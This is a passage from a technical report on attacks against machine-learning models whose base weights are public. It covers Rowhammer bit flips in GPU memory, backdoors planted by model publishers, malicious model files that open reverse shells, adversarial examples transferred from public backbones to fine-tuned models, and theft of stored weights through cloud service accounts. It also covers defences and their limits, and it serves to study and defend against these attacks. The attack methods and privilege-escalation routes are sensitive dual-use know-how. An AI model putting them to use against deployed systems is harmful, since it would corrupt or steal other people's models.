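On one of Tol and colleagues' machines, $n$ was 34 and $N$ was 32,768, so $P$ is practically 1 for one chosen bit per page, 0.03 for two, and 0.00003 for three. They therefore limited themselves to one flip per page and searched for bits spread across the model.

Tol and colleagues aimed to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger. After ten bit flips in a ResNet-20, the model still classified around 90 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, but it put more than 90 per cent of pictures with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. (The abstract and the introduction differ by about two points on both figures.) Creating a backdoor takes more knowledge of the weights than wrecking the model does. Tol and colleagues cite earlier research on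 stealing models to justify assuming that the attacker has this knowledge, and do not mention public files.

*TFL* aims for similar precision with language models. Its attacker wants false answers to certain prompts and normal answers to all others. The attacker's search uses only the finished weights and a few sample prompts, not the training data or the fine-tuning procedure. If an organisation deploys a public model unchanged, the attacker can download those weights.

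### From ordinary memory to graphics cards

The early attacks targeted a computer's main memory, but most large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips in GPU memory. Eight bits flipped in the four memory banks tested on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

In one experiment, researchers flipped a single bit in each of five public image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80 per cent to below 0.1 per cent, and the other four models' accuracy was no higher. Flipping a mantissa bit had almost no effect.

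The researchers moved the model by a random distance in memory before each attempt, so the flip landed on a different weight each time, and they did not choose which. The models lost 20 per cent of their accuracy on average after two attempts, and more than 99 per cent after eight. According to an earlier simulation that they cite, almost half the weights in a model are vulnerable to this kind of flip. An attacker therefore needs to know the number format but not the weights, so it makes no difference to this attack whether the model is public. The attack failed on 32-bit models only because none of the eight cells lined up with the bit that matters.

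This limits the claim that an attacker needs the weights to make harmful flips. The claim holds for backdoors and other precise effects, and the random flips in *DeepHammer* support it for 8-bit models. But *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* challenges it even there, as its title shows.

A year later, the number of flips no longer limited attackers. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a way to disturb the memory much more intensely. It caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, where *GPUHammer* had caused 16, and 378,000 on the related A5000.

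The new attack also weakens the main defence. *Error-correcting memory* stores extra check bits, which let the card repair one wrong bit in each block of 16 bytes and detect two. In 2025 this stopped the earlier attack, and NVIDIA recommended it, although it made models run 3 to 10 per cent slower. The new attack flips so many bits that two or three sometimes fall in the same block. On an A6000 with error correction switched on, the researchers caused an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the card until it was reset. They also used such errors to gain full control of the machine. An attacker with that control can read any model on it, public or private, and so does not need to download a copy.

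### Three objections

The most serious objection to bit-flip attacks is that the attacker must already be running a program on the victim's hardware. *GPUHammer* also requires the attacker's data and the victim's to be in the same memory bank. That can happen when a cloud company lets customers take turns on one GPU, but not when a customer rents the whole card. NVIDIA offers a setting that blocks this attack by giving each customer a separate part of the memory. *GPUThor* covers a second case, in which an unprivileged program tries to take over a machine with only one tenant, but someone still has to get that program onto the machine.

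Critics also point out that many memory chips resist the attack. Sadi and colleagues argued this in 2021, and added that the attack takes exhaustive preparation and that real attacks were far behind laboratory demonstrations. They were promoting a rival attack that needs no knowledge of the weights. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the RTX 3080 and the A100. The A100 is a data-centre card with a different type of memory. The 2026 attack worked on all four cards tested, all of them workstation cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. The objection is now weaker for such cards, but neither paper shows a successful attack on data-centre cards like the A100.

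The third objection is that even when the owner's file is identical to the public one, the bits in memory may differ. An owner might load 16-bit weights, round them to 8 bits, or compile the model into a program for a particular processor. A list of bits that the attacker prepared for one form is useless for another.

The usual reply is that an attacker can repeat these conversions and get the same bits by applying the same tool to the same file with the same settings. Yan and colleagues therefore assume their attacker knows the software framework, the compiler and its settings as well as the public model. Such an attacker needs to know much more than the name of a file on Hugging Face, and the owner has no reason to publish the extra details.

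Attackers can also target the shared libraries of mathematical routines that compiled models, like other models, rely on. Most owners use these libraries unchanged too. A flipped bit in such a library can make the program take the wrong branch at a decision point. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 decision points in one popular library, OpenBLAS, while a ResNet-50 was running. Only 85 of the reversals lowered the model's accuracy, and 148 caused a crash or a timeout. An attacker has to know which decision points affect accuracy, but can find them using the public library, even if the model's weights are secret.

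### Hiding a known model in memory

Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the public model completely. Each time the owner loads the model, their defence, ObfusBFA, adds random extra parts that do not affect the result. Some are layers that pass on their input unchanged, and others are neurons whose weights are all zero. These additions shift the real weights to new places in memory, so an attacker who aims at the old places hits more or less random bits.

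They tested it with an attack that, like *DeepHammer*, ranks the weights by gradient, and used 10 to 30 flips. They also tried an attacker who knows how the defence works, though not the random choices, and who flips a range of bits around each target to compensate:

| Model | Original accuracy | Attack without defence | Attack with defence | Worst result against the informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
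| ResNet-20 | 85.4% | 11.5% | 82.5% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-32 | 84.4% | 11.8% | 82.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 85.7% | 19.8% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 74.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.3% | 18.1% | 84.4% | 80.2% |

Yan and colleagues call the drop against the informed attacker insignificant, which is fair for ResNet-50 but understates the loss of about nine points in the two smallest models. The defence weakened targeted attacks more, and the success rate of one backdoor attack on ResNet-50 fell from 100 per cent to zero. The defence adds a moderate 6.6 per cent to ResNet-20's running time. The tests did not flip bits in physical memory, which would probably be harder for the attacker.

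The same public file can therefore give an attacker white-box knowledge for one purpose but not for another. ObfusBFA hides where the weights are but doesn't change the model's outputs. Gradients from the public file are as accurate as before, so the defence would not stop the prankster's review.

### When the attacker published the file

The person who uploaded the model can also be an attacker. They know the weights of every unchanged copy and were able to choose them.

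A publisher can train a backdoor into a model's weights before releasing it. The model then passes ordinary tests, and only the publisher knows the trigger. The owner can detect later changes to the file by comparing it with the original, but this does not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original. Tol and colleagues argue that tampering with a stored model is easy to detect, whereas Rowhammer leaves no trace once the program ends. Their point about stored models therefore applies only to changes made after publication. A safer file format does not help either, because the backdoor is in the weights.

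The publisher can also hide code in the file that runs when the owner loads it, and pickle is only one of several formats that allow this. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats of five popular frameworks. The safest formats store only weights, so the developer has to supply the architecture separately. Formats that store a complete model are more convenient but riskier, even when their makers advertise them as secure. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws in products advertised this way, including some in the Keras framework's "safe mode", and each flaw let a malicious file run arbitrary code. Practitioners surveyed for the study tended to trust settings with reassuring names.

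Malicious uploads occur but are rare. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) loaded and ran 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three public sites in the spring of 2026, and watched what each one did to the computer. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. The true number may be higher, because the method misses code that stays inactive during the test. PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, recognised only 56 per cent of the 41.

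One of the 41 opened a *reverse shell*, a connection through which the publisher can type commands on the victim's machine. It was on the site for three days before anyone detected it, and had 108 downloads by then. With code like this, the incoming connection reveals who is running the model and the commands give the publisher access to the hardware, both of which an outside attacker struggles to get. A poisoned model without such code provides neither, so its publisher still has to find out who uses it.

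Either way, the publisher has to persuade people to use the model. Downloads are concentrated on popular models, so a new upload from an unknown account will usually find few users. An attacker who took over the account behind a popular model would reach its existing users, because programs fetch the latest version by default.

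## Models fine-tuned from a public base

The seed company's flower classifier was fine-tuned from a public base, but its finished weights are private. An attacker can still use the base as a surrogate to compute a misleading photograph. Whether that photograph also fools the private model depends mostly on how much the fine-tuning changed and which features matter for the owner's task.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

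If the company freezes the backbone and trains only the head, the classifier computes the same 2,048 features for a photograph as the public model does. An attacker with the public file can calculate these features and how each one changes with each pixel. Only the head, which maps the features to species, is secret.

A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) also leaves the public weights alone but adds a small correction to them. Most of a large model's weights sit in matrices, tables of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. A matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. The owner keeps $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The layer then uses

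$$W' = W + BA.$$

$A$ and $B$ have 32,768 numbers each, so the owner trains 65,536 in total, or 0.39 per cent of the original count. The adapter's *rank* is 8, which means that $A$ condenses the layer's 4,096 inputs into eight sums. The correction depends only on those sums. When all eight are zero, the layer gives the same output as the public one.

The share of parameters trained varies with the model and the adapter's rank. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a ResNet-18 with adapters had 291,554 trainable parameters out of 11,465,516, or 2.54 per cent. In *Elytra* (2025), a rank-16 adapter for a larger image model required training 99.7 per cent fewer parameters than fine-tuning with three layers frozen.

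These small shares are a poor guide to how many stored weights still match the public file. An owner can add $BA$ into $W$ before deployment so that the model needs no extra calculation when it runs. Nearly all of the 16.8 million weights may then differ slightly from the public ones, even though the owner trained only 65,536 numbers. These differences can spoil a bit-flip attack planned using the public file.

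*Full fine-tuning* can change every weight. According to the review *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), the part of the model that extracts features still stays close to the public version. Attacks that use the public model rely on this similarity.

### Why a secret head protects only partly

Take pictures of two pixels again, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$. A public backbone turns them into two features:

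$$z_1 = x_1 - 0.45, \qquad z_2 = 0.1\,x_2 - 0.04.$$

The picture (0.5, 0.9) has the features (0.05, 0.05). An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.1 can move $z_1$ by up to 0.1, but $z_2$ by only 0.01.

Suppose the owner's secret head outputs "tulip" if $z_1$ is above zero and "poppy" if it is below. Darkening the first pixel to 0.4 lowers $z_1$ to −0.05, which changes the output to "poppy". If the head uses $z_2$ instead, no permitted change alters the output, because $z_2$ stays between 0.04 and 0.06. The attacker can see from the public backbone that $z_1$ is easy to change, but can't see whether the head uses it.

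A real head for 102 species combines 2,048 features, so it probably does not depend only on the ones that are hard to move. An attacker who shifts many features a long way will therefore often change the answer, but cannot easily predict the new answer without access to the head.

*Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2019) describes attackers who know everything about the public model, the "teacher", but can only send inputs to the fine-tuned one, the "student". Later attacks require less knowledge. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), the attacker knows neither the owner's task nor the data behind the public model, and computes a single pattern to add to any picture. In *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), the attacker tailors the change to each picture, again without knowing how the owner tuned the model.

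These attacks are *untargeted*, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. That is enough to make the flower app look unreliable, but a fraudster who wants to pass off a cheap bulb as a particular expensive one needs a *targeted* attack. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) notes that the earlier attacks it builds on were untargeted, and counts its own attack as successful only if the model gives the chosen answer.

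### What knowing the backbone is worth

Arakelyan and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on this question. They took 21 public image backbones, which covered five architectures and had been pretrained without human labels. They fine-tuned each one in four ways, adding either one new layer or three, and training either the whole network or only the new layers. They did this on each of four datasets, which were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, containing small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object; a set of cat and dog images; and a set of images of 102 flower species.

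The researchers trained 352 models. Combining 21 backbones, four tuning methods and four datasets gives 336, and the other 16 are probably a second set trained from one backbone for a separate comparison. The researchers attacked each model in turn, using the other models from the same backbone as the attacker's surrogates. This gave about 20,000 comparisons, counting different attacks separately.

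The surrogates, which Arakelyan and colleagues call proxies, are models that an attacker could fine-tune if they knew the backbone but had to guess some or all of the tuning details. The attacker computes the misleading image on the surrogate. The main method for this was *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step many times and trims the total change back to the limit $\epsilon$ after each step.

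The researchers also devised a *backbone attack*, which needs no fine-tuning at all. It looks for a picture $\tilde{x}$ whose features are as different as possible from those of the original picture $x$. If $f_B$ stands for the public backbone, the attack maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x, \tilde{x}) = 1 - \cos\big(f_B(x), f_B(\tilde{x})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of features point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the two-pixel picture, brightening both pixels by 0.1 gives a value of 0.08 and darkening both gives 1.11, so the attacker darkens both. This fools the head that uses $z_1$ but not the one that uses $z_2$. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ is zero at the original picture and gives no direction, so the attack starts from a small random change.

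For comparison, Arakelyan and colleagues ran a white-box PGD attack on each target. They also ran the Square attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, with 10 queries per picture. The backbone attack did much better than the black-box attack and better than almost all the proxy attacks, and it came close to the white-box attack. The paper shows these comparisons in charts and does not print the individual success rates. It does print the average transfer rate for each backbone and dataset:

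| Dataset | Backbone with the lowest rate | Backbone with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.7% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.4% | 99.0% |
| Flowers | 24.9% | 49.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 44.1% | 50.1% |

These rates count every altered picture that the target misclassified, including pictures it would have got wrong without any attack, so they overstate the effect of the attacks by an unknown amount.

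The black-box baseline was also weak, although Arakelyan and colleagues call it strong. They note that black-box methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. In *PubDef*'s experiments, the Square attack lowered the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier from 96.3 to 36.6 per cent with 100 queries per picture, and to 0.2 per cent with 1,000. The backbone attack has a real advantage if the owner allows each customer only a few queries, but the experiments by Arakelyan and colleagues do not establish one for an attacker who can make unlimited queries.

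The proxy attacks weakened most when the attacker didn't know whether the owner had tuned the whole network or only the new layers. Not knowing the training data weakened them less, and not knowing the number of new layers weakened them least. When the owner had trained only the new layers, the proxy attacks were nearly as effective as the white-box attack. They were much weaker when the owner had tuned the whole network, and in that case knowing more about the tuning hardly helped.

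Arakelyan and colleagues also compared the backbone attack with one by an attacker who knows the full recipe. From one public ResNet-50, they trained pairs of models that differed only in batch size, and used one model of each pair to attack the other. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well. Since both models in each pair came from the public backbone, the experiment shows that an attacker who has the backbone gains little from learning the rest of the recipe. It does not establish their conclusion that the public weights are as useful as all the other information, because it did not test an attacker who has the recipe but lacks the backbone.

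Arakelyan and colleagues also measured how evenly each model spread its scores across the possible answers. Whether the owner had tuned the whole network affected this spread for altered pictures but not for ordinary ones. They suggest that such shifts make the attack easier to detect.

### When the task depends on subtler features

A general image backbone represents subjects such as flowers and pets well, but other tasks may depend on features that are harder to alter. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that decide whether a picture is a real photograph or was made by an image generator. Such detectors often consist of a frozen public backbone and a small head, because this takes little hardware and few training examples.

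The researchers built detectors on three public backbones, CLIP, Swin and DINOv2. They tested the detectors on 9,000 pictures from nine generators and 1,000 real photographs. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector had classified the picture correctly beforehand. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | What the attacker has | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
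|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | the whole detector | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Backbone attack | the backbone | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| PGD on one added layer | the backbone and labelled pictures | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Musso and colleagues' attack | the backbone, labelled pictures and a text model | 100% | 99% | 56% |

The backbone attack worked about half as often as the white-box attack, so Arakelyan and colleagues' result does not hold for this task. The change that moves the features furthest overall may not be the one that makes the detector classify a fake picture as real. The head relies partly on features like $z_2$ in the two-pixel example.

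Musso and colleagues made up most of the difference without access to the detector's own head by training a substitute. They collected real and fake pictures and trained a layer on top of the public backbone to separate them. They trained a second layer to do the same for the sentences "this image is real" and "this image is fake", using a public text model to turn the sentences into numbers. The attacker then changes a fake picture until its features move away from the sentence for "fake" and towards the one for "real".

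Despite the paper's title, the attacker needs slightly more than the backbone, but the rest is easy to get. With only 100 real and 100 fake pictures, the attack on the CLIP detector succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time. Changing the number of layers in the detector's head made almost no difference. In these tests, the attacker's pictures came from the same collection that the detector's owner had used. The success rate fell to 85 per cent with pictures from another source, and to 70 per cent when the attacker also did not know how the owner had cropped, blurred and otherwise varied the training pictures.

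Choosing the wrong backbone reduced the attacker's success more. About 56 per cent of attacks still transferred between CLIP and Swin, but attacks computed on either of them worked on the DINOv2 detector only 8 to 10 per cent of the time. The DINOv2 detector was also the hardest to attack when the attacker knew its backbone. Musso and colleagues attribute this to DINOv2's training, which they think makes its features respond more smoothly to changes in the picture, but they did not test that explanation.

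### Derivatives of Segment Anything

The owners of those detectors left the backbone unchanged. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked models whose developers had changed the backbone. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a public model that outlines the objects in a picture. Its image encoder, which serves as the backbone, turns the picture into features, and a small decoder turns the features into outlines. Developers have adapted SAM to mark organs in CT scans, shadows in photographs and camouflaged objects.

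All three derivatives had a retrained decoder and an adapted encoder. The medical encoder had LoRA corrections, while the other two had *adapter layers*, which are small new layers between the existing ones. The attacker had only the public SAM and the picture to be altered, and did not know the derivative's task or training data.

An attack computed on the public encoder can go wrong because its gradients differ from those of the adapted one. The gradient of a deep network is a product of one factor per layer. Write $F_i$ for the factor that layer $i$ contributes in the public encoder, and $H_i$ for the amount by which fine-tuning changed it. For two layers, the product changes by

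$$(F_1 + H_1)(F_2 + H_2) - F_1F_2 = F_1H_2 + H_1F_2 + H_1H_2.$$

A model with dozens of layers has many more such terms, so small changes in each layer can add up to a large change in the direction of the attack. The attacker cannot calculate these terms because the $H_i$ are secret.

Xia and colleagues therefore looked for changes that still work when the gradient is somewhat wrong. Their method adds random noise to the calculation at each layer, in proportion to that layer's gradient, as a stand-in for the unknown fine-tuning. It also starts from a pattern, computed in advance from 20,000 ordinary images, that disturbs SAM's features on most pictures. The attack may change each colour value by up to 10 out of 255.

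For the CT scans, they measured how well the predicted area $P$ of an organ overlaps with its true area $T$:

$$D = 100 \times \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}.$$

A perfect outline scores 100, and one that misses the organ completely scores 0.

| Derivative | Measure | No attack | Best earlier attack | Xia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans | overlap (lower is worse) | 81.88 | 25.7 | 5.22 |
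| Shadows | error rate (higher is worse) | 1.43 | 5.20 | 12.46 |
| Camouflaged objects | similarity to the true outline (lower is worse) | 0.883 | 0.366 | 0.360 |

On the CT scans, a standard attack without the new steps left an overlap of 40.83. Adding only the noise reduced this to 6.34, while adding only the starting pattern reduced it to 37.54. The noise, which allows for the unknown fine-tuning, therefore mattered more than the starting pattern when the task was very different from SAM's original one. The older attacks worked almost as well as the new one on camouflaged objects, which appear in ordinary photographs close to what SAM was made for.

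These results are strong evidence that light adaptation does not protect an encoder, even when the developer retrains everything after it. They also show that a weak result from a simple attack may reflect the attack's limits more than the derivative's robustness. However, none of the three derivatives had a fully fine-tuned encoder.

### Flaws that someone planted in the base

A backdoor that a publisher hides in a public model may also survive fine-tuning. In one experiment in *Poison-then-Hide*, the victim used LoRA to adapt a tampered ResNet-18 from photographs of objects to house numbers. The adapted model classified 96.21 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect it. The attack still succeeded on 54.98 per cent of pictures containing the attacker's trigger.

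The attack was difficult to detect. One recent defence appeared to stop it on other models in the study, but mainly because the defence also rejected most harmless pictures. Another defence worked, but it was built specifically for CLIP models.

Like image models, language models can inherit weaknesses from a public base. *One Leak Away* (2025) finds that weaknesses in the base model's safety training can carry over to models that others fine-tune from it.

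### Where transfer breaks down

Full fine-tuning can defeat an attack even if the base and the derivative agree on the original picture. Suppose it changes the first feature of the two-pixel backbone from $x_1 - 0.45$ to $0.4\,x_1 - 0.15$. The picture (0.5, 0.9) still gives $z_1 = 0.05$. An attacker using the public model would calculate that darkening the first pixel by 0.1 lowers $z_1$ to $-0.05$, but in the fine-tuned model $z_1$ falls only to 0.01 and the answer remains "tulip".

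The proxy attacks of Arakelyan and colleagues often failed in this way once the owner had tuned the whole network, but they report that their backbone attack worked well under either kind of tuning. This seems surprising, since a proxy should resemble the target more than the untouched backbone does. Each fully tuned model may move away from the base in its own direction, which could leave the target closer to the base than to another fine-tuned model. The experiments did not test this explanation. Musso and colleagues left fully tuned detectors to future work, so there is much less evidence that a public backbone exposes fully tuned models than that it exposes frozen ones.

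An attacker cannot tell from a high success rate whether a particular picture will work. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) tried to predict this on several datasets, for attackers with different amounts of knowledge. They found reliable prediction practically impossible without the target's internal parameters, and concluded that transfer poses little threat to real systems.

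That conclusion fits attackers who get one chance and pay heavily for failure. Someone trying to get past a face scanner at a border cannot afford a picture that may or may not work. It fits the flower app poorly, because a vandal can simply upload another picture. If each picture has a 28 per cent chance of success, as in the backbone attack on the DINOv2 detector, and the chances are independent, then the probability that at least one of five works is

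$$1 - (1 - 0.28)^5 \approx 0.81.$$

If the owner keeps a public backbone frozen, the attacker also knows most of the target's parameters, so the target's behaviour is easier to predict than that of a model whose weights are all unknown. The attacker can train several plausible heads on the backbone and keep only the pictures that fool all of them. Those pictures may still fail against the target, because the owner's head may differ from every one the attacker tried.

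### Training a model to resist public surrogates

Owners can use fine-tuning to make a model harder to attack. The usual method is *adversarial training*, in which the owner computes misleading pictures during training and teaches the model the correct answer for each. In *Elytra*'s experiments, models with fewer frozen layers during this training resisted attacks better. But a rank-16 adapter trained for the same purpose did as well as a model with only one frozen layer. Protection therefore depends on what the owner trains the model to do, as well as on how many weights change.

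Adversarial training against a white-box attacker makes a model much less accurate on ordinary images. *PubDef* avoids most of this loss by defending only against attacks transferred from public models for the same task. The owner keeps the weights secret and relies on measures such as query limits to stop other attacks.

The owner first selects three or four public models, which should differ mainly in their training: one trained in the ordinary way, one trained to withstand blurred or noisy pictures, and one or two trained with different kinds of adversarial training. The owner runs PGD on these models to produce misleading versions of the training pictures, then trains the new model to give the correct label for both the original and altered pictures. These attacks depend only on the public models, so the owner can prepare them all in advance, whereas ordinary adversarial training has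 to compute new attacks as the model changes.

The researchers first analysed the choice of model as a game between attacker and defender. In a small version, the attacker picks one of four public models and the defender picks one of four defended models, each good at resisting attacks from one of the public models. If both sides choose as well as possible, the defender's average accuracy is 73 per cent. The defender does better by training a single model against all four attacks equally, which removes the need to guess which attack will come. That model's accuracy was between 90.4 and 96.3 per cent, depending on the attack.

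The main test combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods to get 264 attacks, nearly all of which differed from those used in training. The table gives accuracy on ordinary pictures, then accuracy under whichever of the 264 attacks lowered it most.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
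| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

(On ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, the paper also reports 62.3 per cent accuracy for PubDef under attack.) The zeros show how exposed an ordinary classifier is to an attacker who can try many public models and happens to pick the best one. PubDef loses between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images, while adversarial training loses 11 to 17.

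The protection also worked surprisingly well against attacks not used in training. Accuracy under the worst new attack was lower than under the familiar attacks by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Training against all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about as much. The researchers suspect that misleading changes from different public models have a lot in common, so a few examples cover most of them.

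Training is also cheaper. Let $T$ be the time that adversarial training takes to go through the data once, and $N$ the number of times the owner goes through it. Adversarial training takes $NT$ in total, and PubDef takes about

$$16T + 0.2NT.$$

The $16T$ is for preparing the attacks, which the owner does only once, even when training several versions of the model. For $N = 50$, the total is $26T$ instead of $50T$.

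PubDef protects against only a narrow range of attacks. An attacker who obtains the model's weights can reduce its accuracy to zero. The Square attack, with 1,000 queries per picture, reduced accuracy to 8.8 per cent on CIFAR-10. Adding an existing defence based on random noise raised accuracy under this attack to 75.6 per cent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96.1 to 92.6 per cent. An attacker with enough money could also collect training data and build a private surrogate, and the researchers do not claim that PubDef would stop this.

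PubDef leaves the seed company with another gap. It protects against attacks built on public models that do the same job, which would be other people's flower classifiers. The company's own base is a general ResNet-50, and PubDef's threat model doesn't include someone who attacks that base's features directly. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) addresses this case, with a defender who had no part in the pretraining but controls the fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) also lets the defender change the structure of the finished model. Both assume an attacker who will accept any wrong answer, so neither threat model covers the fraudster who needs a particular one.

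## Models trained on cloud services

The seed company owns no graphics cards, so it uses a cloud provider's machines whenever it fine-tunes a model or trains one from scratch. The provider keeps a copy of the finished weights, and an attacker who manages to open it would get the company's exact weights. If the company followed a published recipe, an attacker could also use that recipe to train a similar model, but not obtain the exact weights.

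### What the customer controls

In the simplest service, the provider rents the company a computer with GPUs. The company installs its own programs, chooses the architecture, uploads its photographs and copies the trained weights wherever it likes. The weights also remain on the provider's disks until the company deletes them.

A managed training service runs the training job for the customer. In SageMaker, the service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the customer puts the training data in Amazon's online storage and either picks a built-in algorithm or supplies a training script. SageMaker then starts the machines. The customer's request names the *bucket*, or storage area, where AWS should save the results. AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Processes Training Output* explains that when training ends, SageMaker copies the final model files out of the closed environment where the program ran.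 The customer can then download them.

The request also lists the training settings, such as the size of each update step. AWS warns customers not to put passwords in these fields. Someone who can view the request but not the bucket would learn part of the recipe ($F$ in the notation of Arakelyan and colleagues) without getting the weights.

A fine-tuning interface leaves the customer with the fewest choices. The customer picks a base model from the provider's list, uploads examples, and gets back the name of a tuned model it can send requests to. On Amazon's Bedrock, custom models are "managed and stored by AWS", according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, and AWS uses the examples only for fine-tuning. AWS tunes a private copy of the base model and does not share the customer's data with the base model's developer, who also has no access to the accounts in which AWS runs the model.

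| | Rented machine | Managed training | Fine-tuning interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the architecture | the customer | the customer, sometimes from a list | the provider, through its list of base models |
| Who handles the data | the customer's programs, on the provider's hardware | the provider's service, running the chosen algorithm or script | the provider's service |
| Where the weights end up | on a rented disk | in the customer's bucket | in the provider's own storage |
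| Can the customer take them away? | yes | yes | often not |

A customer who can't download a model's weights depends on the provider to keep the model running. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Since 7 May 2026 it has refused organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there, and since 2 July it has also refused those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Nobody will be able to start a new job after 6 January 2027, according to a company email that a customer quotes in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum. Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

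If the company tunes a closed model through such an interface, an attacker can't download the base model and use it as a surrogate, as they could with a public one. An attacker who wanted to steal the model files would have to take them from the provider, because the company doesn't hold them.

### Who can open the stored weights

The providers of all three services keep a copy of the trained model, and the person most likely to misuse it may be someone who has the customer's credentials. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM have carried out when companies hired them to run security tests. In one scenario, the attacker finds an organisation's AWS credentials in a public code repository. If those credentials give read access to the storage and the training service, the attacker can list the organisation's models and download them.

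This thief has all the model's weights, whether the owner fine-tuned a public model or trained a private design. Hawkins lists possible uses, such as copying the product and computing inputs that the model will misclassify, for instance to get past a fraud detector. Someone whose credentials also give write access can replace the stored model with an altered one, which the owner may then deploy.

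AWS encrypts stored data and lets customers control the keys, which protects the weights from someone who steals a disk. But the training and prediction services have to read the weights, so some accounts must have permission to decrypt them. An attacker who takes over one of those accounts can read the weights too.

### Stealing one model through another

An attacker may not need a person's credentials to steal a model. *ModeLeak*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. The company's researchers tested both flaws in their own Vertex project.

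One flaw was in Vertex's training service, which lets a customer submit a *custom job*, a program that Google runs on machines it manages. The program ran under a *service account*, an identity for software instead of a person, and by default this account could read and change every storage bucket in the customer's project. An employee whose only permission was to start custom jobs could therefore write one that used the account's much broader permissions.

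The other flaw let an attacker use one deployed model to steal the others deployed from the same project. The researchers altered a model so that it opened a reverse shell, then imported and deployed it as any customer might. Vertex ran it in a separate area that Google manages. The researchers' attempts to create, change and delete things there all failed, but the service account could read the files of every other model deployed from the project. The researchers copied them all and used the identification numbers in the folder names to work out which model was which.

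They also found the adapters of tuned language models. An attacker could have taken these files even though Vertex had greyed out the export button for the models' owner.

Palo Alto Networks warns that a thief could use an adapter to replicate the owner's tuning, which is true if the thief also has the base model. With a low-rank adapter, the deployed layer uses $W + BA$, and the stolen file contains only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is public, the thief can rebuild the tuned model locally. If $W$ belongs to a closed model, the thief can't run the tuned model or compute its gradients, though the adapter may still reveal something about the data used to train it.

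Google has fixed both flaws. The attack reached models in one customer's project, and the researchers do not report reaching another customer's. In their scenario, a data scientist downloads a poisoned public model and deploys it alongside the company's private ones. One such mistake could let an attacker steal the weights of models the company trained in-house.

Later findings suggest that the fixes left the broad default permissions in place. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) examines a Vertex feature that spreads a computing job over several machines. A user with the read-only "Viewer" role could click a link in Google's web console and get full control of the main machine. From there, the user could use the same kind of service account as in the custom-job flaw to read and write the project's storage. Google replied that the service was "working as intended" but passed the report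 to its product team.

Palo Alto Networks' *Double Agents*, also from 2026, found a similar problem in the part of Vertex that runs AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls other software to carry them out. A malicious agent could take over its default service account and read every storage bucket in the customer's project, including any weights that a training job had saved there. Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts the service uses, and advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has fewer permissions.

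All of these reports come from companies that sell cloud security, and none describes a theft by a real attacker. But they do show that a stored copy of a model can be accessible to many more people than its owner intended. Whether the model came from a public file would make no difference to the thief in any of these reports.

### What confidential computing protects

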